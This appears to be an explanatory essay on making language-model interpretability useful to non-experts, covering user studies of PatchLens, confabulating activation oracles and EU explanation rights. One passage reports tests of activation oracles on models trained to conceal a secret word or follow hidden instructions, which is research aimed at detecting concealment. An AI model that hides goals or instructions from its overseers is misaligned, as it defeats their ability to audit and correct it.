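Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, had a language model classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing systems. Researchers in other fields rarely explained a model's internal components. They often chose well-known input-attribution tools, probably because the software is easy to use, and nearly half of their papers used explanations in ordinary language. These choices suggest that few people outside the field were looking for explanations of a model's circuits, although the papers were by researchers, not the general public, and the choices may partly reflect which tools existed.

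Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that what people know and what they need are separate questions, so people without technical training do not necessarily need simpler explanations. An auditor with no training in machine learning may need detail about individual cases. A doctor and a patient are both "end users" of a diagnostic model, but the doctor has to justify a treatment and the patient has to decide whether to accept it. People also have knowledge that the developers lack, such as a patient's memory of earlier symptoms.

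In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) thinks mechanistic explanations can serve all these people because mechanisms are nested. Neurons form circuits, circuits carry out steps, and steps produce behaviour, so a developer can read the lower levels while a user gets a simplified overview. For the refused request, the overview might be "the model reacted to the word 'kill' and gave too little weight to the task". The user could have learned most of this by trying the request again with another word. The mechanistic work would mainly help show that the overview is true.

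Rabiza concedes that a system can be open to study without being comprehensible to the people it affects. Even plain-language labels for a network's parts depend on background knowledge, and some parts may not match any familiar concept. The evidence that lay people prefer simplified explanations comes from a 2016 study of another method, and preferring an explanation doesn't mean they understood it. Rabiza calls for studies with real users, which are still scarce for mechanistic explanations.

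### What happened when beginners ran the experiments

*PatchLens*, the browser tool from November 2026, comes with one of the few such studies. Lincroft and colleagues first ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used a programming notebook to examine Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate states into ranked words. They then explored questions of their own.

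Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate states ranked "steward" highly before the model produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". A single prompt can't show whether the model associates jobs with gender in general, and the students had trouble designing experiments that could. Another student generated so many variations that there were too many graphs to read.

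Most students said they had learned something from the workshop, but those who had been most confident in their understanding of language models at the start became less confident. Several had no opinion of the method, or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the instructors. Several wanted to change the model's internal states as well as read them, so *PatchLens* includes activation patching, which users do by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's.

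#### The trial

Lincroft and colleagues then recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to *PatchLens*, with a guided tutorial, and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how a transformer is built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| Measure | *PatchLens* | Transformer Explainer |
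|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Different prompts run, in total | 211 | 27 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with *PatchLens* to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may have taught people more, and *PatchLens* is unlikely to have had more than a tiny advantage. One question used the word "weights", which only the Transformer Explainer group had encountered. Excluding that question reduced the group's lead to 0.91 of a question. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the trial can't show how much either group learned.

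The difference in prompts is much larger, but the tools' designs encouraged it. *PatchLens* shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that learners write their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. What people wrote is more informative than how much they wrote. They mostly kept the form of a tutorial example and changed its content. One unit shows that a model has access only to what is in its prompt, and a participant tested this by asking for their mother's name, which they claimed to have mentioned the day before. This sensible experiment suggests that beginners can ask good questions after seeing examples of them.

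About 45% of the Transformer Explainer group mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with about 9% of the *PatchLens* group. The *PatchLens* group more often had trouble operating the interface. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability.

Lincroft and colleagues limited the test to material that either tool could teach, so none of the 13 questions asked what a logit-lens readout or a successful patch shows. The trial therefore shows that people without training can carry out these experiments, but not that they interpret the results correctly.

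It also leaves open whether people use AI more sensibly afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from studies of other teaching. In one study, a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong advice, and made them ignore more of its correct advice. In another, a two-hour workshop helped students judge a model's answers more accurately.

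### A result doesn't display its own limits

From the workshop and earlier research, Lincroft and colleagues identified five challenges in adapting these techniques for beginners:

- **Activations have no readable form.** A tool has to turn vectors into words or charts, and the students couldn't relate the usual charts to the model.
- **Running an intervention is only part of an experiment.** The learner also has to find prompts with a predictable next token, interpret the output and decide what to try next.
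- **A useful result can look like a malfunction.** When a patch leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher learns something about where the information isn't. A beginner may think the tool is broken.
- **The result doesn't show how far it can support a conclusion.** A researcher supplies the missing qualifications from experience.
- **The model differs from familiar products.** Many open models lack the instructions, memory and tools of an assistant such as ChatGPT, so a lesson about one may not carry over to the other.

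The fourth challenge is the most serious because it remains even when the tool works perfectly. When a learner drags the state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt and gets "Paris", the result covers only one activation and one pair of prompts. The output doesn't show this limit, so the learner could naturally conclude that the model keeps the tower's location in that cell.

*PatchLens* tries to prevent this by explaining each view's limits next to the view, because a learner is unlikely to connect a result with a warning from an earlier screen. Lincroft and colleagues accept that this version only partly succeeds.

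Participants' ratings of their own understanding give some reason for concern. In the *PatchLens* group, these ratings exceeded test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one in the other group. One of the *PatchLens* group's lowest scores was on the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct, which is probably what an ordinary user most needs to know. But many people gave nearly the same rating to every topic, so the ratings may have exceeded accuracy more because the group scored lower than because the tool created false confidence.

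### People already over-read simpler explanations

There is more evidence about saliency maps, which highlight the words or pixels that most influenced an output and look much easier to understand than a circuit. Schuff (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowdworkers, in English and German, how important they took the highlighted words to be. The highlighting was supposed to convey importance scores, but other properties of the text and the display distorted the crowdworkers' answers. Replacing the highlighting with bar charts reduced some of the distortion, as did adjusting the colours to compensate for people's misjudgements.

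Technical training doesn't reliably keep people from misjudging a model, even when they have explanations to help them. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which both machine-learning practitioners and ordinary users made this mistake. Access to explanation tools often led people to trust the models too much, and an explanation could make users more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Kaur and colleagues also propose, based on a theory of how people make sense of events, that someone with a plausible explanation has little reason to look for a more accurate one.

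A doctor, for example, might see a list of the symptoms that most influenced a model's suggested diagnosis. The list may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model saw only a few similar patients during training, so it isn't a reason to trust the diagnosis.

Similar mistakes seem likely with mechanistic explanations, although nobody appears to have tested this directly. Readers will take a feature label such as "deception" in its ordinary sense. They won't know that someone may have chosen the label after reading a handful of texts, or that the feature may respond to fiction about liars. A diagram of connected features looks even more complete than a highlighted sentence, and checking it takes more expertise.

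Activation patching may mislead people a little less than word highlighting does. A highlighted word may not have caused the answer, whereas a successful patch does show that the activation can change the answer. The more likely mistake with patching is to generalise too far from one result, and a tool can let people discover this by trying a second pair of prompts.

### Asking another model to explain the activations

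Instead of teaching people to read activations, researchers can train a language model to read them and answer questions in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to explain. The copy, called an oracle, receives a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?" along with some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the original model to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder:

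$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction has the same direction as $v$ but a length of 1. Multiplying it by the length of $h$ makes the added vector as long as $h$, the vector already there, so it is likely to affect the oracle's output.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked it to predict the words before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models that had learned to hide something:

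- When models gave hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier interpretability method managed 4%.
- When a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.
- When models had learned facts about invented people, the oracle answered questions about those facts correctly about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An oracle without the special training scored about 5% in the open models.

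These tasks are deliberately hard, and the oracle matched or beat every method it was compared with on three of the four main tests. That makes it useful to an auditor, who can follow up a lead with other experiments. It is less useful to someone who simply wants an answer, because it usually gives one even when it has little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly and that they didn't train it to express uncertainty. The oracle is also opaque, like the model it explains, so users can't see how it reached its answer.

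#### Can a reader tell a good answer from an invented one?

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and got less vague answers, but their oracles still frequently invented details. Some oracles also tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, even though its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well (AUROC of 0.83). A researcher can use those scores, but a person who sees only the word "No" can't.

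One remedy is to ask the same question several times. In a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept an answer only when at least eight agreed. This happened for 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of the kept answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, a user would get about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 replies of "I don't know".

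That is far safer for someone who can't check the answers. But the 94.3% comes from a task where the researchers knew the secret words, and on another kind of question an oracle could give the same wrong answer ten times. A company offering such a product would also have to tell users that most of their questions will get no answer, and it may be reluctant to do so.

An oracle can also be right simply because it reconstructed the prompt and answered from the text, as anyone reading the prompt could. This is possible because activations contain a lot of information about the prompt. The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the text from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. A user could compare the reconstruction with the real prompt and notice invented details. However, an accurate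 reconstruction shows only that the activation contains the prompt, not what the model concluded from it.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to describe activations in prose, have a similar problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four versions that Anthropic had released. A second model that saw only the descriptions could answer questions about the original text 79% to 86% of the time, so the descriptions contained plenty of real information. But 76% to 93% of the claims in them had no support in the original text or contradicted it.

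Both results can be true because the descriptions often get the gist right and the details wrong. One text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was giving someone's full name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A researcher who knows the tool will keep the gist and ignore the names, but a newcomer would probably trust the names most because they seem the most precise.

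An unsupported claim isn't always false, because a model can infer something that the text doesn't mention. For the same reason, such claims are hard to check. A reader can compare a name with the prompt, but has nothing to compare with a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a test". When Lek and colleagues retrained such tools on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the descriptions got better at reproducing the activations. Their alternative training method slowed the increase but didn't eliminate the problem.

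### What European law requires

A rejected loan applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. Two relevant articles of the EU's AI Act protect different people.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the business using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it properly. In the loan example, the company supplying the model therefore has duties towards the bank. Article 86 concerns the applicant. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that this article applies when a deployer bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's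 main elements.

#### When the duties apply

Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for the uses listed there, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date is now 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into certain products covered by EU product-safety law.

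The start date for Article 86 is less obvious because the article is in a different chapter of the Act. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide to the original timetable, gives 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which accounts for the amendment, concludes that in practice the right follows the high-risk timetable and begins on 2 December 2027. The later date seems more likely to be right, since the right depends on a system being high-risk and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems.

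Until then, the applicant can turn to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, involving the company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step was concise and intelligible enough. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result might meet that standard. The GDPR right is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, because it covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 can also apply when a bank employee makes the final decision.

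#### Would a mechanistic explanation be enough?

A circuit on its own would almost certainly not satisfy Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role in a procedure. That procedure may include a cut-off score and an employee who can overrule the model, while a circuit covers only the model. An applicant also couldn't learn from the circuit which parts of their application counted most, unless somebody translated it. The Court's objection to describing every step would apply even more strongly to a list of neurons.

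*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that act in several steps. Existing legal duties mostly concern systems and decisions, so companies are more likely to comply by keeping records of inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes than by publishing a model's reasoning. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further, using credit scoring to argue that automatically generated explanations are inadequate in law. Whether a decision was justified also matters in law. A bank could explain exactly how an applicant's postcode lowered their score without showing that it was entitled to use the postcode.

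Sharkey and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that understanding a model's internals could help people enforce their right to an explanation. The most plausible way is to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose the bank says that income decided the case, but the model inferred the applicant's neighbourhood from the name of their school and relied on that. Changing the postcode and running the model again would miss this. An auditor could look for neighbourhood information in the model's activations, alter it and see whether the decision changed. The applicant would need only a short, accurate statement of what the auditor found.

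The applicant would still have to trust the auditor, who would need access to the model. The same kind of work could also serve the purpose of Article 13 if it led the supplier to warn banks in plain terms about a known weakness. But regulators can't yet rely on such findings to show that a model is free of a forbidden influence. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), verifying claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent is a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights anyone can inspect.
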